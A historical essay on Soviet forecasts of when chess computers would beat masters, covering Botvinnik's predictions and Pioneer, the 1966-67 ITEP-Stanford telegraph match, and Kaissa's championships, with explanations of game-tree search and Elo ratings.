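# Soviet predictions of when chess computers would beat masters and champions

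## How machines play chess, and the first Soviet forecasts, to 1965

Computer chess became a research subject in 1950, when the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a paper on how a computer might choose its moves. Within a few years, chess players and mathematicians in the Soviet Union were arguing about whether a computer could ever beat a master, and how soon. The best known of them was Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer who won the world chess championship three times between 1948 and 1961. From about 1960 he said that machines would come to outplay the best humans. After losing his title for the last time in 1963, he set out to create what the International Chess Federation's biography *Mikhail Botvinnik* calls an "electronic grandmaster". That work led to a program called Pioneer. The argument over whether machines could outplay the best humans ended in 1997, when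 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.

### What it means to beat the masters

A forecast that machines will beat the masters can refer to at least four events. A machine might win one game against a master, or it might win a match (a series of games). It might play well enough over many games to earn the rating of a grandmaster, the highest human title, above international master and master. Or it might beat the world champion in a match. The first of these events can come decades before the last, so a forecast that gives a year without naming the event is hard to judge right or wrong.

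Elo ratings give an idea of the distances. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, calculated from a player's results, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, sets out the formula. A player rated x points above an opponent should on average score a share p of the points, where

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)).

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. With a 200-point rating lead, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or just under 0.76. Over ten games, that is about 7.6 points to the weaker player's 2.4. Leaving draws aside, the weaker player has about a 94 per cent chance of winning at least one game but less than a 2 per cent chance of winning more than half, so a machine could beat a master in a single game long before it could win a match.

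Regan writes that players loosely call anyone rated above 2200 on this scale a master, while the international master and grandmaster titles require 2400 and 2500. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851. A master rated 2200 could expect to score two or three points in a hundred games against him at that level. FIDE adopted the Elo system only around 1971, so the forecasters of the early 1960s spoke of titles rather than ratings.

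### How a program chooses a move

A chess program lists its legal moves from the current position, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on. The resulting branching structure is called the game tree. Each level of the tree is one ply, a single move by one side. Very few lines reach checkmate within any practical depth, so the program has to stop somewhere and score the position at the end of each line.

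The formula that produces the score is called the evaluation function. An early Soviet example is in a chess program written around 1961 by a group under Mikhail Shura-Bura at the Steklov Institute of Mathematics. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Shura-Bura's Program*, the program counted a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3.5, a rook as 5, a queen as 9.5 and the king as 109, more than all the other pieces combined. It then adjusted the total for things like mobility, pawn structure, control of the centre and king safety. Apart from the king's, these piece values fall within the ranges that Regan gives for much later programs.

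Minimax is the rule for choosing a move from these scores. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has three replies to each. After A, the three resulting positions score +2, +1 and +4 for White, measured in pawns. After B, they score 0, +5 and +6. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth +1 and B 0. White therefore plays A, even though the two highest scores follow B.

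Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the program has found that A is worth +1, it looks at the first reply to B and finds a score of 0. It can now drop B, because Black has a reply that makes B worse than A, whatever the other two scores are. Here the program evaluates four positions instead of six. The saving is much greater in deeper trees. Friedel, in *Computerschach*, assumes 35 legal moves a turn and calculates that a four-ply search has 1.5 million final positions, which alpha-beta can reduce to about 2,500. At six ply it reduces nearly two billion to about 90,000. These are best-case figures, and a program gets near them only if it tends to look at the best moves first.

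Friedel traces the idea to a program that researchers in Pittsburgh designed in 1958. Schaeffer, a computer scientist, credits a Soviet author, Alexander Brudno, with the first paper on it, in 1963. So the technique had barely been published when Soviet players made their forecasts in the early 1960s.

Shannon had described two ways to search. A full-width search, his type A, examines every legal move down to a set depth. A selective search, his type B, examines only the moves that look plausible, so it can go deeper with the same amount of computation. Michael Brudno (2000), in *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*, assumes that an average middle-game position has 20 legal moves, of which a human would consider about five.

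The table below applies both numbers to the M-20, a Soviet mainframe that ran at about 20,000 instructions a second according to Chessengeria's *Moscow 1963 Grandmaster vs Computer*. The times are based on an assumed hundred instructions per final position, a figure chosen only for illustration, and leave out any saving from alpha-beta.

| Depth | Positions, 20 moves a turn | Time on an M-20 | Positions, 5 moves a turn | Time on an M-20 |
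|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ply | 8,000 | 40 seconds | 125 | under 1 second |
| 5 ply | 3.2 million | about 4½ hours | 3,125 | 16 seconds |
| 7 ply | 1.28 billion | 74 days | 78,125 | 6½ minutes |

Anyone thinking of full-width search would conclude from the left half of this table that a strong machine was a very long way off. Searching two ply deeper requires a computer 400 times as fast, and the program still misses whatever happens one move past its limit. Programmers call this the horizon effect. The search stops when the program appears to be winning, though the next move would refute its line.

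Selective search supports a much shorter forecast. Friedel cites the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that grandmasters consider on average only about two moves in a position. A program that could choose its candidate moves with anything like that accuracy would not need to wait for faster hardware. But Friedel notes that grandmasters, including those who were expert in computing, could not even begin to write down how they recognised a sensible move. Michael Brudno points out that a selective program that finds the right move four times out of five will blunder once every five moves.

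The date a forecaster gave for a machine victory depended a good deal on whether he thought someone could put a master's judgement into a program, and on how much further progress he expected from early success. Friedel says that the programmers of the 1950s had hardly got their first weak games out of their machines before they imagined an electronic world champion was in sight. He compares their mistake to one that Edgar Allan Poe made in 1836. Poe thought that once someone had found the principle by which a machine could play chess at all, merely extending it would make the machine win, and extending it further would make it win every time. Each extension is much harder than the last because the tree of possible moves keeps growing.

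### Botvinnik before 1966

Botvinnik favored selective search early. The Chessprogramming wiki dates his interest in computer chess to the 1950s and records that he discussed it on Dutch television in 1958 with Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion. The wiki's *Pioneer* article dates his idea of a computer grandmaster to the same year. In 1960 he lectured on people and machines at the chessboard at the Humboldt University in Berlin, and in 1961 the magazine *Chess in the USSR* published his article under the same title. Botvinnik's *Men and Machines at the Chessboard* (1961) introduced English readers to the subject in *The Soviet Review*.

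Botvinnik's clearest surviving answer to a question about timing comes from shortly afterwards, and it is evasive. In an interview from the January 1962 issue of the British magazine *CHESS*, reproduced in Winter's *Chess and Computers*, the interviewer asked him in how many years computers would become a serious factor in the game. Botvinnik gave no number, replying that he believed "the time when an electronic machine will begin to play chess" was "not far off". Beginning to play chess is also a lower threshold than any of the four. Taken literally, it had already happened, since the Steklov program had played games and a Soviet chess bulletin had published two of them in 1961. Presumably he meant playing in some more serious sense, but he did not say which.

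Chessengeria attributes a bolder forecast to Botvinnik, saying he claimed in the 1960s that a machine of master strength was several years away at most, and that Euwe replied it would take at least 100 to 150 years. The page gives no source for either figure. Botvinnik's is hard to reconcile with the caution of the 1962 interview, and it would be unwise to count it as a dated forecast without his original words.

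### Other forecasts, and the doubters

Soviet mathematicians and science writers also wrote about chess computers. The physicist and journalist Voldemar Smilga wrote an article for *Chess in the USSR* in 1956, "Is a chess automaton possible?", and another in 1963, "Electronic grandmaster". Bezborodov and Orlov (1961) published the 26-page *Машина играет в шахматы* ("A machine plays chess") in a popular mathematics series. These publications show interest in the subject, but no forecast from before 1966 in which a Soviet mathematician names a year has come to light.

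The dated forecast from this period came from a chess player, Yuri Averbakh. Early in 1963 he and two other grandmasters, Vasily Smyslov and David Bronstein, discussed on Moscow television whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. P. H. Clarke summarised the discussion in the April 1963 issue of the *British Chess Magazine*, and Winter reprints the passage. Averbakh held that "in about 35 years' time", or about 1998, scientists would be able to design a machine good enough to "compete with masters and even grandmasters". Competing with grandmasters is well short of beating the champion in a match, so Averbakh did not quite answer the question put to the panel. The wording is Clarke's English summary, and Averbakh may have hedged it differently in Russian.

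Smyslov, who had been world champion in 1957–58, compared chess with music. He thought a machine could never play better chess than a man, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human fantasy. Unlike forecasts in years, his argument did not depend on how fast computers are. Winter quotes him in April 2004, after a computer had found one mistake after another in a game he had counted among his best: "the computer can outdo anyone now."

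Bronstein took a position between the two and supposed that by 2000 there would be separate championships for men and machines. His forecast was about how people would organise chess. Separate titles would make sense whether machines were far too strong for humans or merely a different kind of competitor, so the forecast doesn't show how strong he expected machines to be.

In *The Algorithm as a Chess Player*, a chapter of a book on computers and planning, Botvinnik (1970) writes that grandmasters become irritated when asked whether a machine needs to play chess well. They call it idle talk and say that in any case the answer is far in the future, "perhaps 50 years". Some scholars, he adds, thought it enough to make the machine a second-rank player. Botvinnik presents these views in order to argue against them. He doesn't name the grandmasters or say when they said this, so the 50 years has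 no definite starting point. The figure suggests that Averbakh's 35 years was relatively optimistic for a grandmaster.

Writers in the United States had similar doubts. Time magazine's report on the 1960 title match between Botvinnik and Mikhail Tal called the machine "unlikely to triumph over the mind". In a New York book of 1963, which Winter also quotes, I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg were sure that a robot would one day play very skilfully, but they expected humans to keep the world championship "for centuries to come" unless someone built a fantastically fast electronic brain.

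### How strong the machines were

In 1963 Bronstein played a program running on an M-20 computer in Moscow, at first without his queen. According to Chessengeria, the machine kept exchanging pieces until Bronstein saw that he was going to lose. He then mixed up the pieces and promised a rematch on equal terms.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *M-20* dates the game on equal terms to 4 April 1963 and gives the full score. Bronstein opened with the King's Gambit, an old attacking line in which White offers a pawn on the second move. The machine took the pawn, then went after White's pieces with one knight, which made seven of its first eleven moves. By then it was ahead by a rook, a bishop and two pawns, having lost nothing. But its king was stuck in the middle of the board, with Bronstein's queen, bishop and two knights ready to attack, and on move 12 the machine moved the king further forward.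 The score ends with checkmate on Bronstein's 23rd move. According to Chessengeria, play stopped earlier for lack of time, after the machine had thought for very long over its 13th move. Someone may have added the later moves to complete a won position.

The game went as one would expect for a program that counts material over a few ply. Its search covered the captures but not the attack they allowed. One informal game is thin evidence, but together with the queen-odds game it roughly suggests that this machine could win with an extra queen and had no chance without one. Chessengeria rates the published machine games of the period at beginner level.

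The programmers' own estimates were modest as well. *The mystery of Alex Bernstein* (Markoff, 2019), a discussion among computer-chess historians, quotes a 1965 paper by Marat Evgrafov and Igor Zadykhailo, two members of the Steklov group. They wrote that "only small isolated groups" worked on a chess machine, and only "from time to time". They also reported that the mathematician Georgy Adelson-Velsky had claimed, in a seminar talk at Moscow State University, that his program had reached roughly the fourth category, a grade near the bottom of the Soviet scale for players. They could not check the claim, because Adelson-Velsky had published none of the program's games and no chess program anywhere had yet played a match against another. Poor access to computers was probably not the reason for such modest results, since Markoff judges that American and Soviet chess programmers were about equally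 well equipped in those years.

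## The ITEP–Stanford match and Kaissa's world title, 1966–1980

The first match between two chess programs followed a 1965 visit to the Soviet Union by John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". A group in the mathematician Alexander Kronrod's laboratory at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics (ITEP) in Moscow challenged him to the match. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Stanford-ITEP Match*, Kronrod thought McCarthy's program was the best in the United States.

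### The two programs

Alan Kotok had written the American program as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with Elwyn Berlekamp, Michael Lieberman, Charles Niessen and Robert Wagner, under McCarthy's direction. They finished it in 1962, and McCarthy later moved to Stanford University. The program ran on an IBM 7090 for the match.

Georgy Adelson-Velsky, Vladimir Arlazarov, Anatoly Uskov and Alexander Zhivotovsky wrote the Soviet program, with advice from the chess master Alexander Bitman. It ran on an M-20, the weaker of the two machines in the match, with 24,000 bytes of memory. *Programming a computer to play chess* (Adel'son-Vel'skii, Arlazarov and colleagues, 1970), the team's own paper, describes programs that they devised for the M-20 between 1961 and 1966. Some accounts mistakenly say that the program ran on an M-2, an older Soviet computer.

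The Soviet program used full-width search to a depth that its operators could set. They chose 3 ply for the first two games and 5 ply for the other two. The American program searched selectively. It looked eight ply ahead, but it kept only four moves on the first ply, three on the second, two each on the third and fourth, and one on each of the last four. The number of lines it followed was therefore

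4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 48.

With 20 legal moves a turn, a full-width search to the same depth of eight ply would follow 25.6 billion lines. The American program looked further ahead than its opponent, so it could follow only a very small share of them. It discarded about sixteen of its own twenty moves before searching any of them, then kept only three replies to each move that was left. If it discarded the best reply, the other six ply of search could not recover it.

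A selection rule must be extremely reliable to keep the best move throughout a whole game. If it keeps the best move 95 per cent of the time, the chance that it never discards the best move over 40 moves is 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent. Not every such omission loses a game, but many will against an opponent that examines every capture a few ply deep.

Accounts differ on whether the American program used alpha-beta pruning. Michael Brudno, in *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*, says it did not, while others say the students added it at McCarthy's suggestion. Alpha-beta only saves time. At best it would have cut the 48 final positions to 13, and the program would still have played the same moves unless someone had used the time saved to widen the search.

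### Four games by telegraph

The match began on 22 November 1966. Both programs played the endgame very badly, so the two sides agreed to call any game a draw if neither program had given or announced checkmate by move 40. The Soviet program drew the first two games, searching 3 ply deep. Michael Brudno judges that the American program stood slightly worse in one and much worse in the other. The Soviet program won the other two games at 5 ply, for a final score of 3–1.

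Game 3 shows how the selective search failed. The American program, playing Black, moved the same knight five times in a row. Before the last of these moves, on move 12, a white pawn was attacking the knight, whose only safe square was f8. The program moved it to g5. White attacked it again by advancing another pawn to h4, leaving it no safe square. White captured the knight on the fourth ply, counting Black's move to g5 as the first, well within the program's eight-ply range. Presumably the pawn advance was not among the three replies the program kept, or the retreat to f8 was not among its four candidate moves.

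On move 15 the Soviet program, playing White, took a pawn on h7 with a rook that Black could have captured. The English chess writer Leonard Barden, quoted in a June 1967 *Chess Review* item that Winter reprints, called the capture "undoubtedly the most brilliant move ever made by a computer". If Black takes the rook, White's queen gives check on g8, the king can go only to e7, and White's bishop takes the pawn on g5 with checkmate on the fifth ply. A 3-ply search would have stopped at the queen's check, with White having given up a rook for a pawn. A full-width 5-ply search was certain to find the mate. The American program moved its rook to safety instead and lost on move 19.

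In game 4 the American program had White and went wrong even earlier. Black's queen and knight were threatening a joint check that would force the king to move and cost White the corner rook. White could have blocked the queen's line by developing a knight to c3. The program pushed a pawn to c4 instead, and Black took the rook on the fourth ply. Checkmate came on move 41, so the Soviet program must have announced it in time to satisfy the 40-move rule.

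Botvinnik thought the match important enough to add a chapter on it, *On the Computer Match*, to a book that was already in press (Botvinnik, 1970). Michael Brudno quotes his verdict that the American program's rule for rejecting moves was designed so that "the machine threw out the baby with the bath water". Botvinnik was criticising only that particular rule, and he continued to favour selective search and built his own program, Pioneer, on it. Most other programmers drew the opposite lesson, and nearly all the best programs after about 1970 relied mainly on full-width search.

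The match was weak evidence for either view. It had only four games, two at each of the Soviet program's search depths, and the American program was old. The Computer History Museum's *John McCarthy, artificial intelligence pioneer, playing chess at Stanford's IBM 7090* says McCarthy used an improved version, but Michael Brudno says the program lacked several techniques that had appeared since 1962. A selective program with a better rule for choosing which moves to examine might have done much better.

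Sources also disagree on the dates of the match. Michael Brudno's essay dates its start to November 1967, which is impossible because *Chess Review* had already printed a position from game 3 in June. Some sources give its length as nine months and others as a year. Mikhail Donskoy, who later joined the Soviet team, recalls that the telegrams went once a week. If the four games ran side by side at a move a week, the longest, at 41 moves, would have taken a little over nine months. That pace also gave the M-20 plenty of time for a 5-ply search, which would probably have taken hours without pruning.

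### Did the programmers forecast anything?

Someone who trusted full-width search could in principle have used the match to make a forecast. Searching one ply deeper takes twenty times the work, so if computers double in speed every 18 months, each extra ply takes roughly six and a half years, or about half as long with alpha-beta at its best. A program that searched 5 ply in 1967 would then reach 7 ply under the same conditions somewhere between 1974 and 1980. But the forecaster would also need to know how many ply a program must search to play like a master, and could not learn that from games between two weak programs.

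The published accounts of the match and the later championships don't quote Kronrod, Adelson-Velsky, Arlazarov, Donskoy or their colleague Alexander Brudno predicting when a machine would beat a master or the world champion. This is weak evidence that they never made such a prediction. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a three-page article by Arlazarov and Bitman, "Will the machine beat man?", published in *Chess in the USSR* in 1968. That article is the obvious place to look for any year the team predicted.

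When critics accused Kronrod of wasting computer time on games, he made his best-known remark about chess, that it was the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly geneticists had used for much of their experimental work. The comparison implies that a chess program is worth building for what it teaches, whether or not it beats a champion. McCarthy (1989) took up the remark in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* and complained that chess had served this purpose only to a small extent, because the sport and the commercial market had overshadowed the research.

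### Kronrod's dismissal and the new program

Kronrod lost his post partly because of the complaint about computer time. He and Adelson-Velsky were among many mathematicians who signed a letter defending Alexander Esenin-Volpin, a fellow mathematician whom the authorities had confined in a psychiatric institution for his anti-Communist views. The Communist Party reprimanded Kronrod for signing, and the ITEP physicists, who wanted the computer for their own problems, used the reprimand as a pretext to push him out. The Moscow Pedagogical Institute dismissed him from his professorship at the same time, which effectively ended his career.

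Donskoy's history of the program, translated in the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kaissa*, dates the letter to 1969. The laboratory then broke up, and most of its members moved with Arlazarov to the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. Adelson-Velsky lost his right to teach at Moscow State University. At the new institute the group came under Alexander Brudno, who wrote the 1963 paper on alpha-beta. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brudno in Moscow*, he led the team that created Kaissa. In 1970 Donskoy, who had studied under Kronrod and Adelson-Velsky, began working on ways to reduce the search.

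The new program ran on an ICL System 4/70, a computer of British design. It still used full-width search, but with several additions that later became standard:

- **Bitboards.** The program stored facts about the board as strings of 64 bits, one for each square. A single string can mark every square that White's pawns attack, for example, and the computer can compare it with another string in very few operations.
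- **The null move.** The program let one side skip its turn. If that side still stood well enough to refute the opponent's last move, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, so the program could abandon the line without searching it in full.
- **Forcing variations.** At the end of the normal search the program went on looking at captures, checks and replies to checks, so that it did not score a position in the middle of an exchange. This reduced the horizon effect.
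- **Use of time.** Kaissa had a stored library of about 10,000 opening moves, could think while its opponent was thinking, and decided how much of its time to spend on each move.

The basic scoring of pieces hardly changed. The manual of a 1990 version for personal computers gives a pawn 2 points, a knight or bishop 7, a rook 10 and a queen 19. These are exactly double the values that the Steklov group used around 1961. The improvement therefore probably came more from better searching and faster computers than from any change in piece values.

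In 1972 *Komsomolskaya Pravda* arranged a two-game match between the program and the newspaper's readers, and its chess columnist named the program Kaissa, after the goddess of chess. The readers voted by post on one move a week from January to November, and won 1½ to ½. Michael Brudno notes that Boris Spassky, then the world champion, had also scored half a point against the readers the year before.

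The coincidence is weak evidence of how Kaissa compared with Spassky. Two games are too few to reliably show which player is stronger, even when the gap is large, and Kaissa could spend hours on a move without getting tired. Over the board, it played at amateur level.

### Stockholm, 1974

The newspaper match made Kaissa known abroad and led to an invitation to the first World Computer Chess Championship, held in Stockholm in August 1974. Donskoy sat in the hall with a telephone while the program ran in Moscow. He had promised the officials at home second place, and he recalls being the only participant not aiming for first. His promise is the only prediction by a team member recorded in these accounts, and it was too cautious, as Kaissa won all four of its games.

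Michael Brudno counts 13 programs in the field, while Schaeffer lists 12 in *CHESS*. Schaeffer's table supports the higher number. Its scores add up to 27 points, but 12 programs playing four rounds can share only 24. Thirteen programs would share 28 if the one left without an opponent in each round received a point, so the table is probably missing a program that scored one point.

Kaissa did not play the tournament favourite, Chess 4.0, which David Slate and Larry Atkin had written at Northwestern University and which also relied on full-width search. Chess 4.0 lost to another American program, Chaos, in the second round. Kaissa beat Chaos, as *Computer Chess and Search* recounts, and finished a point ahead of Chess 4.0. Kaissa and Chess 4.0 then drew an exhibition game. Kaissa had earned its title under the rules, but one drawn game could not show which program was stronger.

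None of these results measured how far the programs were from a human master, because a program at any level can win every game against weaker programs. Rating a program on the human scale meant entering it in human events. The American program Mac Hack had played in several in the 1960s, with three wins, three draws and twelve losses, which put it at about 1400. Michael Brudno puts Kaissa and Chess 4.0 at about 1650 in the early 1970s, the level of a strong high-school player. By the Elo formula, a 1650 player should score about four points in a hundred games against a master rated 2200. If Kaissa was 200 points better than that estimate, it should have scored about twelve.

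Donskoy himself is a little kinder, placing the 1974 program at the weak end of the Soviet first category, two grades below master. Adelson-Velsky had claimed roughly the fourth category for his program by 1965, so by the team's own estimates it had climbed three grades in about nine years. That was fast, but these were the grades where avoiding simple blunders matters most, and a full-width search is good at avoiding them. The next two grades would not necessarily come as easily.

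### Toronto, Linz and the end of the project

Kaissa lost its title at the second championship, in Toronto in August 1977. In the first round it played Black against Duchess, a program from Duke University. On move 34 Duchess had Kaissa's king in check, and the obvious reply was to move the king to g7. Kaissa instead put a rook on e8, where White could take it for nothing, and went on to lose. The tournament's spectators included Botvinnik, the 92-year-old master Edward Lasker and the commentator David Levy, an international master who beat Kaissa that year. Nobody watching the game saw a reason for the rook move, which looked like a blunder.

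Afterwards the programmers entered the king move and had Kaissa continue from there. It found a queen sacrifice on f8 for White. Black has to take the queen, and checks from the bishop and rook then force mate. Kaissa had avoided this mate by giving up the rook. Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) blamed the defeat on a bug the team had overlooked after reprogramming Kaissa a few weeks earlier. A bug may have damaged its play elsewhere in the game, but the rook move came from a correct calculation.

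So a program could already find a forced line that strong human players had missed while still being much weaker than they were. Every white move in the mating line is a check, which leaves Black few replies, so searching the line takes little computation. Most decisions in a game against a master do not involve such forced lines. Sports Illustrated reported that the best computers could outplay their own programmers in complicated tactical positions but were weak in positional play, and it called them "no match for masters".

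Kaissa won its other three games and shared second place with Duchess. Chess 4.6, a later version of the 1974 favourite, won all four of its games and took the title. It and Kaissa again did not meet in the tournament, and this time Chess 4.6 won their exhibition game.

At the third championship, in Linz in 1980, Kaissa scored two points out of four. Accounts of its place range from fourth to seventh. In Schaeffer's table five programs finished ahead of it and five others had the same score, so it tied for sixth to eleventh in a field of 18. Belle, the winner, used circuit boards built specially for chess. Kaissa ran on an IBM 370/168, the same model it had used in Toronto.

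Michael Brudno attributes the end of the project to the Soviet government, which after 1974 wanted the programmers to do practical work. It transferred Arlazarov's group to another institute to develop database software, and Kaissa received only minor changes from then on. He adds that the Soviet victory helped American researchers get better funding. Donskoy dates the transfer to July 1977, a month before Toronto, and says that by 1980 the team's computers had fallen so far behind that there was no point in entering again. The two explanations are compatible, since a full-width program without new ideas or faster hardware stays at about the same strength while its rivals search deeper every year. In 1990 Donskoy and eight colleagues rewrote Kaissa for the IBM PC, and the new version shared fourth place among eleven programs at a computer tournament in London.

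## Botvinnik's Pioneer program and his later forecasts, 1968–1995

While Kaissa's programmers were improving full-width search, Botvinnik was trying to do without it. He believed that a machine would reach master strength by copying how a master thinks, and that people could find out how masters think. Pam (1981), in *De schaakcomputer*, quotes his reasoning from *Computers, Chess and Long-Range Planning*, the 1970 English version of a book Botvinnik had published in Moscow in 1968. Botvinnik wanted programmers to drop all talk of talent and miracles of the mind. He argued that chess obeys objective laws that are still unknown but can be discovered. As evidence he pointed to children, such as Bobby Fischer, the United States champion at 14, who use these laws without being able to state them.

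A gifted child shows that a brain can learn to pick good moves, but it doesn't follow that the player can write down how. Boris Stilman, who programmed for Botvinnik from 1972, recalled that Botvinnik believed all masters intuitively use a general algorithm, or a small collection of them. Stilman also repeated another scientist's joke that the project began because Botvinnik did not foresee the difficulties of programming and Stilman did not foresee those of playing chess.

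### From a target to a tree

In his memoir *Achieving the Aim*, Botvinnik (1981) describes racking his brains over the algorithm until February 1964, when he began to write his thoughts down and could at last "visualise" the problem. Because checkmate is usually too far away to guide a search, his method starts with the goal of winning as much material as possible within the range that the program can calculate. In a tree that he later published, the king is worth 200 points, so mate counts as the largest possible gain of material.

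Botvinnik called the route a piece takes to reach a target and win material a trajectory. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Trajectory*, a rook, bishop or queen must be safe from capture on each square where it stops, and each square it slides over must be empty. A rook on a1 can reach a piece on h5 in two moves, by stopping on either a5 or h1. The defender can guard the stopping square or block the rook's path.

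Botvinnik presented the idea at the Moscow Central Chess Club in 1966. Georgy Adelson-Velsky, of the ITEP team, was sceptical, but Vladimir Butenko, a young man from Novosibirsk, liked it and programmed it on an M-20. For each kind of piece he used a 15-by-15 table with the piece in the centre. Every other square held the number of moves the piece needs to get there on an empty board. One table covers every starting square because no two squares on a chessboard are more than seven files or ranks apart.

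The same tables give all the shortest routes between two squares. For each square on the board, the program adds the number of moves needed to reach it from the start and the number needed to go from it to the target. If the total equals the number of moves needed to go from start to target, the square lies on a shortest route.

Botvinnik used "horizon" to mean the number of half-moves a piece may take to reach its target. This differs from the horizon effect in full-width search. It also differs from the length of a line, because one line can include the paths of several pieces on both sides. According to the memoir, Botvinnik talked with his host, the mathematician Nikolai Krinitsky, for three hours before realising that Krinitsky had missed the distinction.

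The program then builds a zone around each attacking trajectory. The zone contains the enemy pieces that can arrive in time to block the route or capture the attacker, and the friendly pieces that can arrive in time to stop them. The program ignores everything else on the board. Botvinnik added zones to the model in 1969 or 1970, and Butenko left around then to write his own program.

The program searches only moves that belong to some zone, and it abandons a line once the attack can no longer succeed in time. In *Computers in Chess*, Botvinnik (1984) gives the usual argument for selective search, that a computer can search a narrow tree much deeper than a wide one. A machine that can examine a million positions reaches between four and five ply if it considers 20 moves a turn, but 20 ply if it considers two, which is roughly what de Groot found in grandmasters.

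Like Botvinnik's scheme, the American program in the 1966–67 match kept a few moves and discarded the rest. Botvinnik's scheme has a better reason for keeping a move, which is that the move must have a purpose, such as bringing a piece towards a target or stopping a piece from reaching one. But it fails just as badly if the best move has a purpose that its rules do not cover.

### The Réti study

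Botvinnik's best-known test was a pawn ending by Richard Réti. White has a king on h8 and a pawn on c6, and Black has a king on a6 and a pawn on h5. White moves first and has to draw, which looks hopeless because Black's king can easily stop the white pawn, while White's king is two moves too slow to catch the black pawn.

White draws by moving the king along the diagonal to g7, f6 and e5. The number of moves a king needs to reach a square is the larger of the number of files and the number of ranks it must cross, so a diagonal route can be as short as a straight one. The table shows this for h2, where the king can catch the black pawn, and d6, where it can help its own pawn promote.

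| Square | Moves from h8 | Moves on to h2 | Total to h2 | Moves on to d6 | Total to d6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g7 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| f6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| e5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The direct distances from h8 are also six and four, so all three squares lie on shortest routes to both places. If White starts by moving the king to h7 instead, reaching d6 takes five moves. Black has no good answer to the diagonal walk. If Black keeps pushing the pawn, the white king turns towards its own pawn and both sides get a queen. If Black spends two moves capturing the white pawn, the white king gains the two moves it was short of and catches the black pawn on h2.

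The study suits trajectories and zones very well because each pawn has a route to promotion, the enemy king has a route to stop it, and White's king also has a route to support its own pawn. In his memoir, Botvinnik dates the first "small human tree", apparently for this study, to 28 January 1977 and counts 54 moves in it. He called it "certainly a remarkable event in cybernetics".

The tree in the 1984 book was smaller still, with 28 positions. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world correspondence chess champion, examined it in a 1993 article. Hudson (1994) posted an early draft of the article to an internet newsgroup under the title *Berliner paper about Botvinnik*. Berliner found a line in which Black's king steps to b5 and lets the white pawn promote, a move that a program with real knowledge of pawn races should not need to try. In another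 line, Black's king moves illegally to b7, where the pawn attacks it, and White captures the king. Programs often detect illegal moves this way, so this line is only wasteful. But in a third line, the king moves to b7 with the pawn still on c6, and White does not capture it. Berliner concluded that the program had only the knowledge it needed to produce the kind of tree Botvinnik wanted.

He added that any leading program of the time could have solved the study in a few seconds with a nine-ply search. With about six legal moves a turn, a nine-ply search has about ten million final positions, which alpha-beta pruning reduces to about 9,000 at best. Pioneer's tree was therefore hundreds of times smaller, but a full-width search could also have solved the study. The experiment was evidence of how economically Pioneer searched, but from only one position.

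Botvinnik picked eleven such compositions for testing but stopped after three, saying they had given him the information he needed. In the memoir, he concluded that a program also needs a library of earlier knowledge to produce a small search tree, and that Pioneer would have difficulty without positional understanding.

### Forecasts and promises

In his 1968 and 1970 books, Botvinnik claimed that a machine could learn to play chess at master level, but he didn't say when. He mentions "perhaps 50 years", but that was the grandmasters' estimate. He wanted the machine to get what he called a "higher education" in chess.

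He did name a date in 1973. Computable, a Dutch computing magazine, found in its archive a short article about his visit to a Philips office in West Germany. He and Yakov Estrin, another Soviet player, used an office computer to go through some moves of a game he had won in 1964. Botvinnik then observed that "in one or two years" software would have advanced far enough for even a computer with a fairly small memory, such as an office computer, to appear as an artificial "chess player". (The wording is a translation of the magazine's Dutch.)

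This forecast is about machines in general and sets a deadline of 1974 or 1975, though Botvinnik presumably had his own algorithm in mind. He did not say how well the machine would play, and even a program that knows the rules but loses to beginners is an artificial chess player of a kind. If he meant a master, the forecast was very bold, because he did not yet have a working program. Paul Rushton and Tony Marsland, two researchers in Canada, noted in a survey the same year that nobody had announced the completion of a program based on his ideas.

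The program was named Pioneer in 1977, after the organisers of the Toronto championship had invited it to play. It was not ready, and Botvinnik went as a spectator. There he told Sports Illustrated that man is limited, gets tired and changes his program very slowly, whereas "Computer not tired, has great memory, is very fast." He was speaking about machines in general and gave no year. His argument is slightly odd, since speed and memory help a full-width program at least as much as they help one that copies a master. Edward Lasker disagreed, saying, "Some thoughts you can't program."

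In the spring of 1978 Botvinnik spent a week lecturing in West Germany on the state of Pioneer. The trade paper *Computerwoche* reported on the lectures in April and in July ran another article, headlined (in translation) "Pioneer prepares for the contest". The headline was the newspaper's wording and gave no date for the contest. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the universities of Mannheim and Dortmund and the American firm Control Data each granted the project half a year of computer time in 1978.

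The memoir ends with a conversation in which the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa told the chemist Nikolai Semyonov that Botvinnik hoped to build an artificial chess master that would surpass human players. Semyonov said this was impossible in principle. Botvinnik answered that if a human being is really clever, his automaton should be more intelligent than he is. He closed the chapter by asking, "But will this be the case?" This was a cautious ending for a man who had spent some fifteen years on the problem, and again he set no deadline.

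By March 1981, Botvinnik's promises about Pioneer had become conditional. Pam reported that month that he was waiting to show the program until it reached master level. If he meant this literally, Pioneer would have had to surpass nearly every existing program before its first public game, and nobody could have watched it improve until then.

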